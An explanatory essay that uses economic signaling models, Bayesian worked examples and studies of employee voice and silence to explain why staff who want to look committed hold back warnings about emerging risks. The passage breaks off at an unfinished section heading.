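# How showing commitment at work delays action on emerging risks

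## What it means to signal commitment, and where warnings get delayed

Organizations sometimes act on a danger long after their own staff first noticed it. One explanation is that employees gain promotion, trust and standing by appearing dedicated, optimistic and loyal to the organization's mission, which gives them a reason to play down risks. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have each studied parts of this process, and accident investigators have described similar behavior at space agencies and manufacturers. The process also matters for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because their employees may be the first to see that a new system is dangerous.

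For example, an engineer at a company that makes electric heaters might find that one test unit has scorched its own casing. The heater ships in six weeks, and two colleagues have just worked through a weekend to keep that date. At the planning meeting, the manager asks each person whether anything threatens the schedule, and the engineer says the schedule is fine. She means to look at the unit again when she has time, so she has not exactly lied, and she has avoided being the one person there who seems less committed than the rest.

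### How dedication works as a signal

A commitment signal is behavior by which an employee shows dedication to the organization or its mission. The word "signal" has an exact meaning in economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant is and has to infer it from what the applicant presents. Spence used "signal" only for features, such as education, that a person can change at some cost, including time and psychic strain. His critical condition is that the signal must cost less for people who have the hidden quality than for people who lack it. Otherwise, everyone sends it to the same degree and the employer learns nothing. People can send a signal without thinking of it as signaling.

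Spence illustrates the condition with a numerical example in which less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A level *y* of education costs less productive workers *y* and more productive workers *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker nets 2 − *y\** by reaching the threshold and 1 by skipping education, so skips it if *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − *y\**/2 by reaching the threshold, so does so if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly and confirms the employer's beliefs. The employer learns no more with a threshold of 1.9 than with one of 1.1, but the higher threshold costs the productive workers far more, and nothing in the example brings it down.

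Spence named promotion inside organizations as another place to apply this reasoning. In law firms, for example, junior lawyers, called associates, either become partners after some years or have to leave. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, collected data from two large firms and concluded that promotion by billable hours leads associates to work inefficiently long hours. According to a summary by Bleakley (1997), in *Observations*, the partners they surveyed cared most about the quality of an associate's work. But partners have poor information about most associates, and about a third treated hours as a very important indicator of quality. Associates ranked hours as the most important factor in promotion. *The earnings premium for overtime work revisited* (Work in Progress, 2016), a sociological account, argues that in some occupations long hours serve to set a standard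 of commitment that most workers cannot meet, whether or not the work requires them.

People can also fake commitment. *80 Hours and Counting*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, describes Erin Reid's research on employees who "pass", meaning that their superiors see them as fully devoted to long hours while they quietly work much less.

Employees can fake optimism more easily than they can fake long hours. An employee who believes in the schedule can comfortably say that it is fine. A doubter who says the same thing feels uncomfortable, and may lose reputation if the heater later catches fire. That difference could in principle let a manager tell believers from doubters. But if the reward for sounding confident far outweighs the discomfort and risk, doubters will copy believers, and the manager can no longer learn anything from a cheerful answer. Sacrifices such as turning down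 a better-paid job elsewhere probably do distinguish employees who are loyal to a mission from those who are not, but employees can also signal loyalty by not objecting, which requires very little sacrifice.

Spence noted that a feature can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability but not another. Long hours may well show stamina, but they are much weaker evidence of good judgment about hazards. Unbroken agreement may even suggest poor judgment, since it comes most easily to people who haven't looked closely enough to worry. In his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, Spence (2001) observed that signals are uncomplicated when both sides want to communicate accurately. The engineer and her manager would both rather not sell a dangerous heater, but they also both want to look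 good to their superiors, and that conflicts with exchanging accurate information.

### From noticing a danger to acting on it

Wanting to look committed can interfere with any step in responding to a danger. Someone has to notice the danger, judge it serious and say so. Then someone with authority has to listen, someone has to decide what to do, and the work has to change.

The delay can start before anyone has a concern to report. The engineer could run ten more heaters overnight to see whether the scorching recurs, but she would have to book the test bench and explain why, and asking would suggest she had doubts. She also has to decide what the scorch means. It is convenient to blame a bad batch of plastic, and more so with each unit that scorches without catching fire. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the long-run version of this "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance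 of a departure from standards because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Speaking is the step researchers have studied most directly. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone higher in the organization, and silence as withholding such input. A person must know about a problem to be silent about it, so an engineer who never saw the scorch does not count. In a later review, which Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarizes, Morrison leaves out complaints made only to peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. Whether speaking is worthwhile depends on what the speaker expects to lose and on whether the warning is likely to change anything.

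Two more terms describe the setting in which people make that choice. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or questioning a plan. Edmondson (1999) defined it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. It differs from team spirit, and Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* points out that close-knit groups can suppress disagreement. Safety culture is a broader term for the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats danger when safety conflicts with other goals.

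Loyalty can lead an employee to speak up or to stay silent. The economist Albert Hirschman, whose work informs much of this research, saw voice as a means of "changing the objectionable state of affairs", and a person who cares about the company has more reason than most to want it changed. But *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* (Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon, 2018) points out that loyal workers may also stay and suffer in silence, hoping that things will improve. Colleagues can add to the pressure to keep quiet. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in a book excerpt that Financial Advisor published as *Bias Blindness and How We Truly Think*, wrote that as a team converges on a decision, it gradually suppresses public doubts and comes to treat them as "evidence of flawed loyalty".

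Even when someone voices a warning, the person who hears it also has a career to consider and may ignore it. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war describes a large-scale example. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that the inquiry praised the military's can-do attitude but found that leaders had "a tendency to focus on the most positive interpretation of events" and that many of them ignored negative reports from the ranks. Those reports had traveled some way up the hierarchy before leaders discounted them. When ministers and the chief of the defence staff visited Iraq, they found a situation very different from the one reported to them.

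The decision may rest on figures that someone has already made to look better. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo have written about executives' honest overoptimism. Flyvbjerg (2013), commenting on their work in *Delusions of Success*, argues that they underrate a second source of bias: people deliberately "cook" forecasts to get ventures started. An executive who approves such a plan may be acting sensibly on the numbers he has. Even after a decision to stop, a team that prides itself on delivery can keep most of the work going, for example by redesigning the casing while production continues on the old one.

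Even if each of these effects is small, together they can stop many warnings. If nine in ten warnings get through each of the six steps, only 53% lead to a change in the work (0.9⁶). If eight in ten get through each step, 26% do.

Many warnings do get through, but late. Delay is the time from the first perception of a danger inside the organization to protective action, meaning a step that reduces exposure to the danger, such as stopping a test, postponing a launch or calling in outside help. If the engineer tells her manager on 24 March and the manager halts production on 7 April, the delay is 35 days, and 21 of them passed before anyone with authority knew. Some of that time may have been well spent, since she might have needed a week to learn whether the scorching would recur. Commitment signaling accounts only for the time she would not have taken if looking committed had no value to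 her. The dates alone don't show how long that was, so it is important to consider other possible causes of a late response.

### Other explanations for a late response

At least five other explanations can produce the same delay, or something that looks like it afterwards:

- Nobody knew. In that case investigators should find no trace of the concern in documents from before the harm, and the delay has no starting point.
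- Managers knew the risk and accepted it. This can be reasonable. American negligence law, as Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain, asks whether the cost of a precaution was lower than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size; if it wasn't, going without the precaution was not negligent. A real acceptance of risk usually leaves behind an estimate and the name of whoever approved it. If staff had softened the estimate to please their superiors, though, the commitment explanation comes back in.
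- Staff obeyed orders. They objected, a superior told them to carry on, and they did. Fear of dismissal is enough to explain this without any wish to look devoted.
- No one owned the decision. People talked freely about the danger and the memos circulated, but each department assumed that another one had the power to stop.
- Competition between firms forced the pace. The leaders understood the danger and would have preferred to wait, but they expected a rival to go ahead anyway. More candor among their employees would have changed little.

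These causes often occur together, so the practical question is usually how much each one contributed. The strongest evidence of commitment signaling is that the same person records a worry in a notebook or a message to a friend but expresses confidence in the meeting. Fear of disobeying an order could explain this difference as well as a wish to impress could. The difference is stronger evidence of signaling if people also hid bad news from a superior who had sincerely asked for it, or if they became more candid once candor stopped affecting their prospects.

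### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Most of the detailed evidence about late action comes from investigations of disasters, and people who know that a disaster happened often misjudge how visible the danger was beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that preceded an event, and count more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

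*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments. Students read a short account of an obscure event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. Students who weren't given an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Across all the events and outcomes, reporting an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts students thought mattered. Those told that the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Accident investigators are in the same position when they sort through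 old memos, because they already know the outcome.

A second experiment in the paper asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Attempts to repeat the paper's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, a 2021 study with 890 participants and a fairly large effect (a standardized difference of 0.60), and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled. So the strength of the bias in brief written stories is uncertain.

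Kamin and Rachlinski ran an experiment closer to the judgment an accident inquiry has to make. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city drawbridge. Keeping an operator there through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so the expense made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The students heard nearly the same evidence in two versions. In the one set before any flood, 6 of 25 would have paid for the operator, while in the one set at a trial after a flood, 29 of 51 held that the city should have done so. For about half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, which made almost no difference (56% against 58%). The sample is small, and a trial encourages blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't. Kamin and Rachlinski also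 concede that the error could instead be in the first group, because people may underestimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet.

Studying only disasters adds a separate problem, which would remain even if investigators remembered exactly what they hadn't known beforehand. Fischhoff, in *Judgment and Decision Making*, credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with showing how hindsight led people to blame the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor for missing signs of attack that were hidden among many irrelevant ones. Books about disasters rarely mention the irrelevant signs.

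An invented example shows how much this can distort. Suppose there are 1,000 product launches, and in 300 of them somebody objects and a manager overrules the objection. Ten launches end in a serious accident, including nine of those 300. An investigator who opens only the ten accident files will find an overruled warning in nine, which looks damning. But 97% of the 300 overruled warnings were not followed by an accident. The warnings were still informative, since only one of the other 700 launches went wrong. Whether the managers should have listened depends on the stakes. At a 3% risk, a stop that is certain to prevent the accident pays for itself only if the accident would cost more than about 33 times as much as the stop. That might easily be true for a scorched heater casing, but it often won't be for a late software update.

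The 291 quiet cases are also a mixture. Some of the warnings were wrong, and others preceded near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Launches that a warning did stop are missing from the accident files too, because nobody holds a public inquiry into an accident that didn't happen. To find out whether wanting to look committed delayed an organization's response, an investigator would need the warnings as people wrote them at the time, along with similar warnings that no accident followed and some that stopped the work.

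## A model of why speaking up can look disloyal

The engineer who said that the heater schedule was fine may have judged her own interests correctly. When someone raises an alarm, a manager learns something about both the heater and the person. If alarms come more often from people who care little about the company, a manager who reasons well will think less of anyone who raises one, and employees who foresee this will keep quiet. A worked example shows how large this effect can be, but its figures are only illustrative. How heavily real workplaces penalize people for speaking up would have to be measured.

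### What a manager infers from an alarm

Suppose the heater company has 100 employees, of whom 80 are committed to it and 20 are not, and the manager doesn't know which are which. When the evidence is ambiguous, as with one scorched casing, committed employees raise an alarm 10% of the time and uncommitted employees 40% of the time. Uncommitted employees might welcome a delay, or might not mind annoying the people who worked through the weekend. If all 100 saw such evidence, 8 committed and 8 uncommitted employees would raise an alarm, so the manager should think there is a 50% chance that anyone who does so is committed. Of those who said nothing, 72 would be committed and 12 would not, so the chance that a silent employee is committed is about 86%.

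This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(committed | alarm) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.5

Nobody in the example has to be vindictive. Given those rates, the manager's inference is correct.

Suppose an employee would lose $400,000 in raises and promotions over her career if her manager went from being certain she was committed to being certain she wasn't, and that smaller drops in the manager's confidence would cost her proportionally less. Raising an alarm leaves that confidence about 36 percentage points lower than staying silent would, so it costs her about $143,000. Most of this loss comes from the fall from 80% to 50%, and the rest comes from missing the slight rise that silence would have brought.

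She has to weigh this cost against the chance of preventing a disaster. Suppose her warning has a 10% chance of changing the decision, and avoiding the disaster is worth $5 million to her, counting her job, her shares in the company and her conscience. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the expected benefit of speaking is *p* × 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000 × *p*. She speaks only if this exceeds $143,000, so *p* has to be at least about 29%.

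The firm would want the employee to speak up at a much lower probability of disaster. If a pause costs the firm $1 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 million, the pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster is above 1%. Between 1% and 29%, then, the firm would benefit from a pause but the employee says nothing. Her doubt that anyone will listen explains much of this gap. If she were certain that the manager would act on her warning, she would speak at about 3%. With a 10% chance of changing the decision, she would speak at 1% only if the reputational cost fell from $143,000 to $5,000.

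### When committed people stop speaking

With a threshold of 29%, committed employees will raise alarms less often than before, because few of them will think that one scorched casing makes a disaster that likely. Once the manager notices this, an alarm becomes stronger evidence that the speaker is uncommitted, so the next person to raise one has more to lose. The table shows what happens if uncommitted employees keep raising alarms 40% of the time.

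| How often committed staff raise an alarm | Belief in commitment after an alarm | Belief in commitment after silence | Cost of an alarm | Probability of disaster needed to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 86% | $143,000 | 29% |
| 2% | 17% | 87% | $280,000 | 56% |
| Never | 0% | 87% | $348,000 | 70% |

The threshold roughly doubles between the first two rows, although the heater, the pay and the employee's concern for safety are the same. The spiral has a limit. Even when no other committed employee speaks up about ambiguous evidence, one who thought disaster at least 70% likely would still gain by speaking up.

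Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, builds on a similar argument by Loury (1994). Loury argued that the people most faithful to a community's values also tend to be those who most want to stay in good standing. If the community shuns people who say certain things, its faithful members will be the most careful not to say them. Listeners then have good reason to doubt the loyalty of anyone who does.

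However, the spiral depends on uncommitted employees continuing to speak up, and they might also want to look committed. If they became as quiet as everyone else, raising an alarm would no longer distinguish the two groups, and the penalty for it would disappear. The spiral therefore continues only if some uncommitted employees have their own reason to keep raising alarms.

### Why being right doesn't help

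Morris's model supplies that reason. An adviser receives information about the state of the world, such as whether a heater is dangerous or safe. The information is usually right but sometimes wrong, and the decision maker can't check it. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always wants to push the decision the same way, like an employee who would prefer to postpone any launch. After the decision, the decision maker learns the truth, revises his opinion of the adviser and consults her on a new question.

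Morris proves that whenever the advice contains any information, a warning lowers the adviser's reputation and an all-clear raises it, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the decision maker starts out 80% confident that the adviser is good, the adviser's information is right three times in four, good advisers are honest, and biased ones always warn. By Morris's formulas, that confidence falls to 50% after a false alarm. It falls even after a correct warning, to 75%, because biased advisers warn of every real danger and good ones miss a quarter of them. If the adviser says the heater is safe, confidence rises to 100% even if the heater then catches fire, because a biased adviser would have warned.

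The adviser in this model may care about her reputation only because she wants people to believe her next time, not because she wants a promotion. If the decision maker initially puts the probability of danger at 50%, a warning raises it to 75% when he fully trusts the adviser, but only to 58% when he gives her a 50% chance of being good. So an engineer who cares only about safety might say nothing about the casing this year to be credible about the wiring next year.

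If future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the advice becomes worthless. Good advisers say "safe" more and more often to distinguish themselves from biased ones. Biased advisers then have less reason to warn, because a warning would hurt their reputation more and the decision maker wouldn't believe it anyway. Eventually both kinds of adviser behave alike, so the decision maker learns nothing from either, even when an all-clear is sincere.

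Morris points out that this complete loss of information is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, which is also when it does the least harm. If the decision is important enough, honest advice is possible. This is less reassuring for emerging risks, because people have to judge how important a decision is before they know how bad the danger is. One scorched casing looks minor, but it appears when a pause would be least disruptive.

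Managers may still have reason to draw conclusions about people from what they say. Morris identifies two benefits of doing so: biased advisers exaggerate less when they have a reputation to protect, and the decision maker learns whose advice to trust. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest warnings. A company that attached no consequences to raising alarms might well hear more true ones, but it would also hear more from people who simply wanted a later launch.

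Some experimental evidence suggests that people's statements become less informative when they are concerned about their image. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compared what American college students said in private and in public about sensitive social and political questions. The public statements were less informative, by 30 to 50 percent according to *Political opinions under pressure* (Orlando), an article from Bocconi University. The size of the effect may not carry over to workplaces, because the students, unlike engineers reporting a fault, had no disaster to prevent by being candid.

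### Agreeing with the boss

In Morris's model, the decision maker eventually learns the truth, but managers often learn it years after the performance review, or never. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that in that case workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion, even if the firm wants honesty. The problem begins because the firm needs to get workers to put in effort.

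The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity, such as the best value for a design parameter, and an employee can produce a better one by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can check the employee's estimate only against her own or those of other employees, so she pays more when the employee's estimate is close to hers. But the employee can also earn that money by finding out what the boss thinks and moving the estimate toward it. An engineer whose tests suggest a 5% chance of fire, and whose manager has guessed 1%, will look more competent if she reports 2% rather than 5%.

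Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pull toward conformity tends to centralize decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed this trade-off between incentives and honesty, showing that an optimally designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. The yes-man problem therefore depends on which contracts a firm can write. Few employment contracts specify what an engineer earns for honestly estimating the risk of an unlikely event, such as a fire.

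Overcoming Bias also objects that a sensible boss in Prendergast's model would hide her opinion until the employee had reported, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make theirs obvious. The post suggests that these bosses have superiors who may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, a boss gains from the agreement even when she learns nothing from it.

People also reward agreement when it has no bearing on the work. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which three workers performed a task and a manager chose which of them received a larger payment. The manager could see each worker's performance and their opinions on artistic taste and public policy. When workers could revise their opinions after learning the manager's, a majority did. Some did so even when chance decided the payments,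 but most of the shift was strategic, and workers who had performed worse conformed more. Most managers rewarded the best performer, but a significant proportion favored workers who agreed with them. Tying managers' own pay to the workers' output made them give more weight to performance, but it didn't eliminate the reward for agreement, and workers conformed as much as before.

### When worry becomes the signal

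The model also applies when the manager is worried about fires, since an employee who wants to please her will sound worried too. At a company that prides itself on safety, the rates in the heater example could be reversed, with committed employees raising an alarm 40% of the time and uncommitted employees 10%.

Of the 100 employees, 32 committed and 2 uncommitted would now raise an alarm, so an alarm increases the manager's belief that the speaker is committed from 80% to 94%. Silence reduces it to 73%. The difference is worth about $86,000 to the speaker, who would gain by raising an alarm even if she were sure that the heater was safe. Raising an alarm has become the way to signal commitment, and uncommitted employees lose almost nothing by copying it. The more they do, the less the manager can learn from an alarm about either the speaker or the heater.

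The reversal also doesn't make the company more likely to act. In the example, a warning had a 10% chance of changing the decision, and the new rates don't increase that chance. It could even fall, because a manager who hears alarms every week may stop investigating them. Managers may also reward only talk about risks. A manager can admire the engineer for saying that fires keep her awake at night and still doubt her commitment when she asks for a pause that would cost $1 million.

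A wish to look talented could also lead an employee to dissent. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that when only the employee knows how accurate her information is, she may disobey an instruction so that others will think she is talented. But Morris cites earlier research by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers who want to seem smart sometimes say what everyone expects.

An employee can fake worry as easily as optimism, but long hours are harder to fake. In the law firms that Landers and colleagues studied, the partners share the firm's income, so each gains by promoting associates who are inclined to work very hard. The resulting rat race over billable hours is inefficient, but the partners still learn something from it because long hours take real effort. When the signal is only words, a stronger wish to stand out can make those words completely uninformative, as in Morris's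 model.

Letting employees decide for themselves whether to pause may not solve the problem. Morris notes that an adviser with the power to decide could prove that she isn't biased by choosing a sufficiently extreme action. Where people associate caution with disloyalty, that action would be to launch. An engineer with full authority to stop the heater might therefore approve it too readily, in order to show her loyalty.

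### Where the model fails

The manager in the heater example knows almost nothing about the engineer who speaks up. If the manager has instead worked with the engineer for ten years and is 99% sure she is committed, an alarm lowers that belief only to 96%. Raising the alarm then costs the engineer about $13,000, and she speaks once disaster is about 2.6% likely. A newcomer who the manager thinks has a 50% chance of being committed would wait until disaster was 32% likely. The model therefore fits large organizations with high turnover better than small teams of old colleagues.

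Repeated dealings give a good adviser time to earn trust, but they also make a lie today matter little compared with the many future decisions she hopes to influence. When Morris extended the model to an endless series of decisions, the result was mixed, and in some cases no informative advice was possible even with an extremely patient good adviser.

Many employees care about preventing harm for its own sake. If the heater engineer valued avoiding the disaster at $100 million, as the firm does, she would speak up once its probability reached 1.4%, even with only a 10% chance of changing the decision. Concern for the outcome is therefore a strong remedy for silence in this example, but it won't help if she is saving her credibility for a later warning. A dislike of lying is more dependable in that case, because someone who dislikes lying cares about being honest even when nobody will believe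 her.

A company can also change the conditions under which people speak, for example by polling everyone so that no one stands out. It could reward accuracy, which Morris's model rules out by assumption, but it takes a long time to tell whether someone is accurate about rare events. Someone who correctly says that each of 20 launches has a 5% chance of disaster will usually see at least 18 of them go well.

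Morris's results apply to "soft" information, such as an expert's impression, that the adviser can't prove she had. If she could later prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation would encourage honesty. Early signs of a new danger are often closer to soft information, such as an engineer's sense that the plastic smells wrong, than to provable evidence, such as a photograph of a scorched casing.

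## What studies of employee silence have measured

If the model is right, employees keep quiet partly to protect their standing, and managers do think less of people who raise problems. Interviews and surveys support the first prediction well. Fewer studies have tested the second, and their results depend on what the employee says and whom the researchers compare her with.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organizations lead employees to withhold information about problems on a wide scale. The paper presents a theoretical model and no original data. In a shorter article, *Sounds of Silence*, they cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. This figure measures perceived encouragement, not how many opinions supervisors withheld.

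### The reasons people give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* to find out how employees explain their own silence. The interviews lasted 25 to 45 minutes each. All the interviewees worked full time, in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, while studying part time for an MBA. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them.

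The 85% includes people who reported only one incident. When the researchers asked about speaking up in general, 51% said they felt comfortable doing it, 23% said they did not, and the rest could speak only to some people or about some issues. The interviewees volunteered after hearing what the study was about, which may have attracted people who had an incident to report. However, the researchers point out that MBA students probably like to see themselves as able to speak their minds, so they may have underreported their silence.

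Most interviewees gave more than one reason for keeping quiet, so the shares in the table overlap.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
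| Fear of losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |
| Unsupportive or distant supervisor | 20% |

Some of these reasons fit commitment signaling well. A chemist at a biotechnology firm said of her managers that "they valued loyalty above all else", and that people who did an okay job and never said anything controversial would move up. Other reasons don't fit, because someone who thinks speaking up is pointless will stay silent even if speaking wouldn't hurt her, and so might someone who wants to spare a colleague embarrassment.

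The fear of a label was partly practical, because several interviewees thought a "troublemaker" would struggle to get any work done. Milliken and colleagues speculate that coworkers trust the person less and stop cooperating, so her work suffers, and the poor work then seems to justify the label.

Employees may also follow rules about speaking that they have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of these taken-for-granted beliefs. They interviewed staff at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions that would have helped the company, and then used a survey to see how far the same beliefs extended elsewhere. In the last two studies they developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped to predict silence even after they allowed for other influences. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories*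 (2012), names the five, which amount to the following:

- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, and will take criticism of it personally.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You shouldn't go over the boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The belief that employees need solid data before they speak up is probably the most harmful one when a risk is still emerging. An engineer who holds it would wait for a second scorched casing, and perhaps a third, before reporting the problem.

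According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson observed that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than fear. If so, interviews probably miss some of the silence, since people can't easily report a rule they follow without thinking. The habit may also survive a change of manager. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), a doctoral thesis with three further studies, found that beliefs about speaking up were generally stable.

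### Bad news when no career is at stake

People hold back bad news even from strangers who have no power over them, which psychologists call the mum effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which Rosen and Tesser demonstrated it. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter announced that another participant, who was absent, should call home for some good news or for some bad news. The absent person, who was secretly working with the researchers, then arrived. All but one of the 36 mentioned the message. Of those told the news was good, 82% passed that on, compared with 26% of those told it was bad, even though the person asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

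In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee varied who came into the room. When a bystander came in, 85% of participants told him about the other person's call and whether the news was good or bad. When the person the call was for came in, everyone passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. In an accident investigation, the same pattern would look like someone admitting a worry to a friend but leaving it out of the meeting. That would otherwise be among the best evidence of commitment signaling, but the pattern appeared in this experiment even though no participant had a career to protect.

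People seem to stay quiet partly out of kindness. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) had students imagine glimpsing a close friend's exam score and then being asked about it by the friend. Among the 309 students whose answers he analyzed, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend strongly predicted reluctance (standardized coefficient 0.79). Fear of blame weakly predicted it (0.12), and fear of the friend's poor opinion did not reliably predict it. The students only imagined the conversation, and a boss's opinion matters more to a career than a friend's. Still, the heater engineer's colleagues had just given up a weekend to keep the ship date, so she might have stayed quiet partly to spare them.

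Having a duty to pass on bad news may help people deliver it. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, 35 students played middle managers who were told to relay budget decisions to their subordinates. The students delivered bad news face to face more often than by phone or memo. However, they were delivering it to people lower in the hierarchy, who couldn't hurt their prospects.

### What happens to people who speak up

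Employees' fears that speaking up will hurt their careers could be exaggerated, but there is less evidence on this than one might expect. Nieberle and Fladerer note in *Voice Echoes* that research on constructive voice goes back 50 years, but scholars have only recently begun to focus on its consequences.

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged existing policies and practices with employees who defended them, in three studies summarized in the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*. In data from 281 restaurants, employees who challenged more tended to receive worse performance ratings. That could be because weaker employees complain more, so testing whether challenging itself lowers ratings required an experiment. In the second study, 45 MBA students and working professionals acted as managers and read about an employee who either challenged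 or supported the way things were done. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. A third study, in which 51 teams of four undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain, also linked challenging to lower ratings and less support for the speaker's suggestions.

The loyalty ratings support the model most directly, because the readers judged the employee's commitment by what the employee said. Burris found that perceived loyalty and perceived threat both helped explain the lower evaluations. However, the experiment was small, and the readers had never met the employee, the situation in which the model predicts the largest penalty.

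Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) found in six studies that people who overrated their own abilities gained status in their groups, because their confident manner made them look competent. The studies concerned confidence in oneself rather than in a project, but an engineer who is uneasy about some plastic will find it hard to sound as competent as a colleague who is certain that the schedule is fine.

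In *Speaking up and moving up*, Weiss and Morrison (2019) report a survey and two experiments in which people gave higher status to employees who spoke up than to those who didn't. Participants saw employees who spoke up as more confident and competent in all three studies, and as more helpful in two.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burris compared challengers with people who spoke in favor of existing practice, whereas Weiss and Morrison compared speakers with people who stayed silent. A challenger could rank below a supporter and above someone who says nothing. Status also differs from a performance rating, and onlookers may admire a remark that makes a manager feel threatened. Weiss and Morrison also count both suggestions and concerns as voice, so the gain in status might come mainly from the suggestions.

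### Proposing improvements and warning of harm

Researchers now often distinguish "promotive" voice, which proposes ways to improve the work, from "prohibitive" voice, which warns of something that could harm the organization. MacMillan (2020) notes that listeners can find both challenging. The heater engineer uses promotive voice if she suggests a cheaper thermostat and prohibitive voice if she reports the scorched casing.

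Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*. Employees who proposed improvements more often tended to have better job performance, while those who gave more warnings tended to have worse. A penalty for warning would produce this pattern, but so would a badly run project, which gives people more to warn about and makes their work look worse. When the researchers combined suggestions and warnings into a single measure of voice, it was moderately associated with performance, but the association was no longer significant once they accounted for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond them.

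Peers also seem to treat people who propose improvements differently from people who give warnings. *The social consequences of voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined an experiment with a field study. The field study followed all 36 West Point teams in a military skills competition, according to Psych Safety's *The Social Consequences of Voice*. People who proposed improvements gained status with their peers, which made them more likely to emerge as leaders. Men benefited most. The researchers found no such gain for people who gave warnings. Missing out on status is less frightening than being punished, but it is still a disadvantage when colleagues are competing for the same promotion.

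*The Social Aftershocks of Voice* reports two experiments and a daily study of employees and their coworkers. It found that proposing ideas made people proud, while warning of problems made them anxious because they were unsure how others would react.

An employee who wants to seem engaged can therefore offer many suggestions and no warnings, so her manager can't infer from the suggestions that she is holding nothing back. The engineer, for example, could make ten suggestions at the planning meeting and still not mention the scorched casing. Morrison's later review discusses a meta-analysis and six-month panel study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), which found that separate psychological systems drive voice and silence. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, also found signs that the two are distinct.

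### Whether loyal employees hide problems

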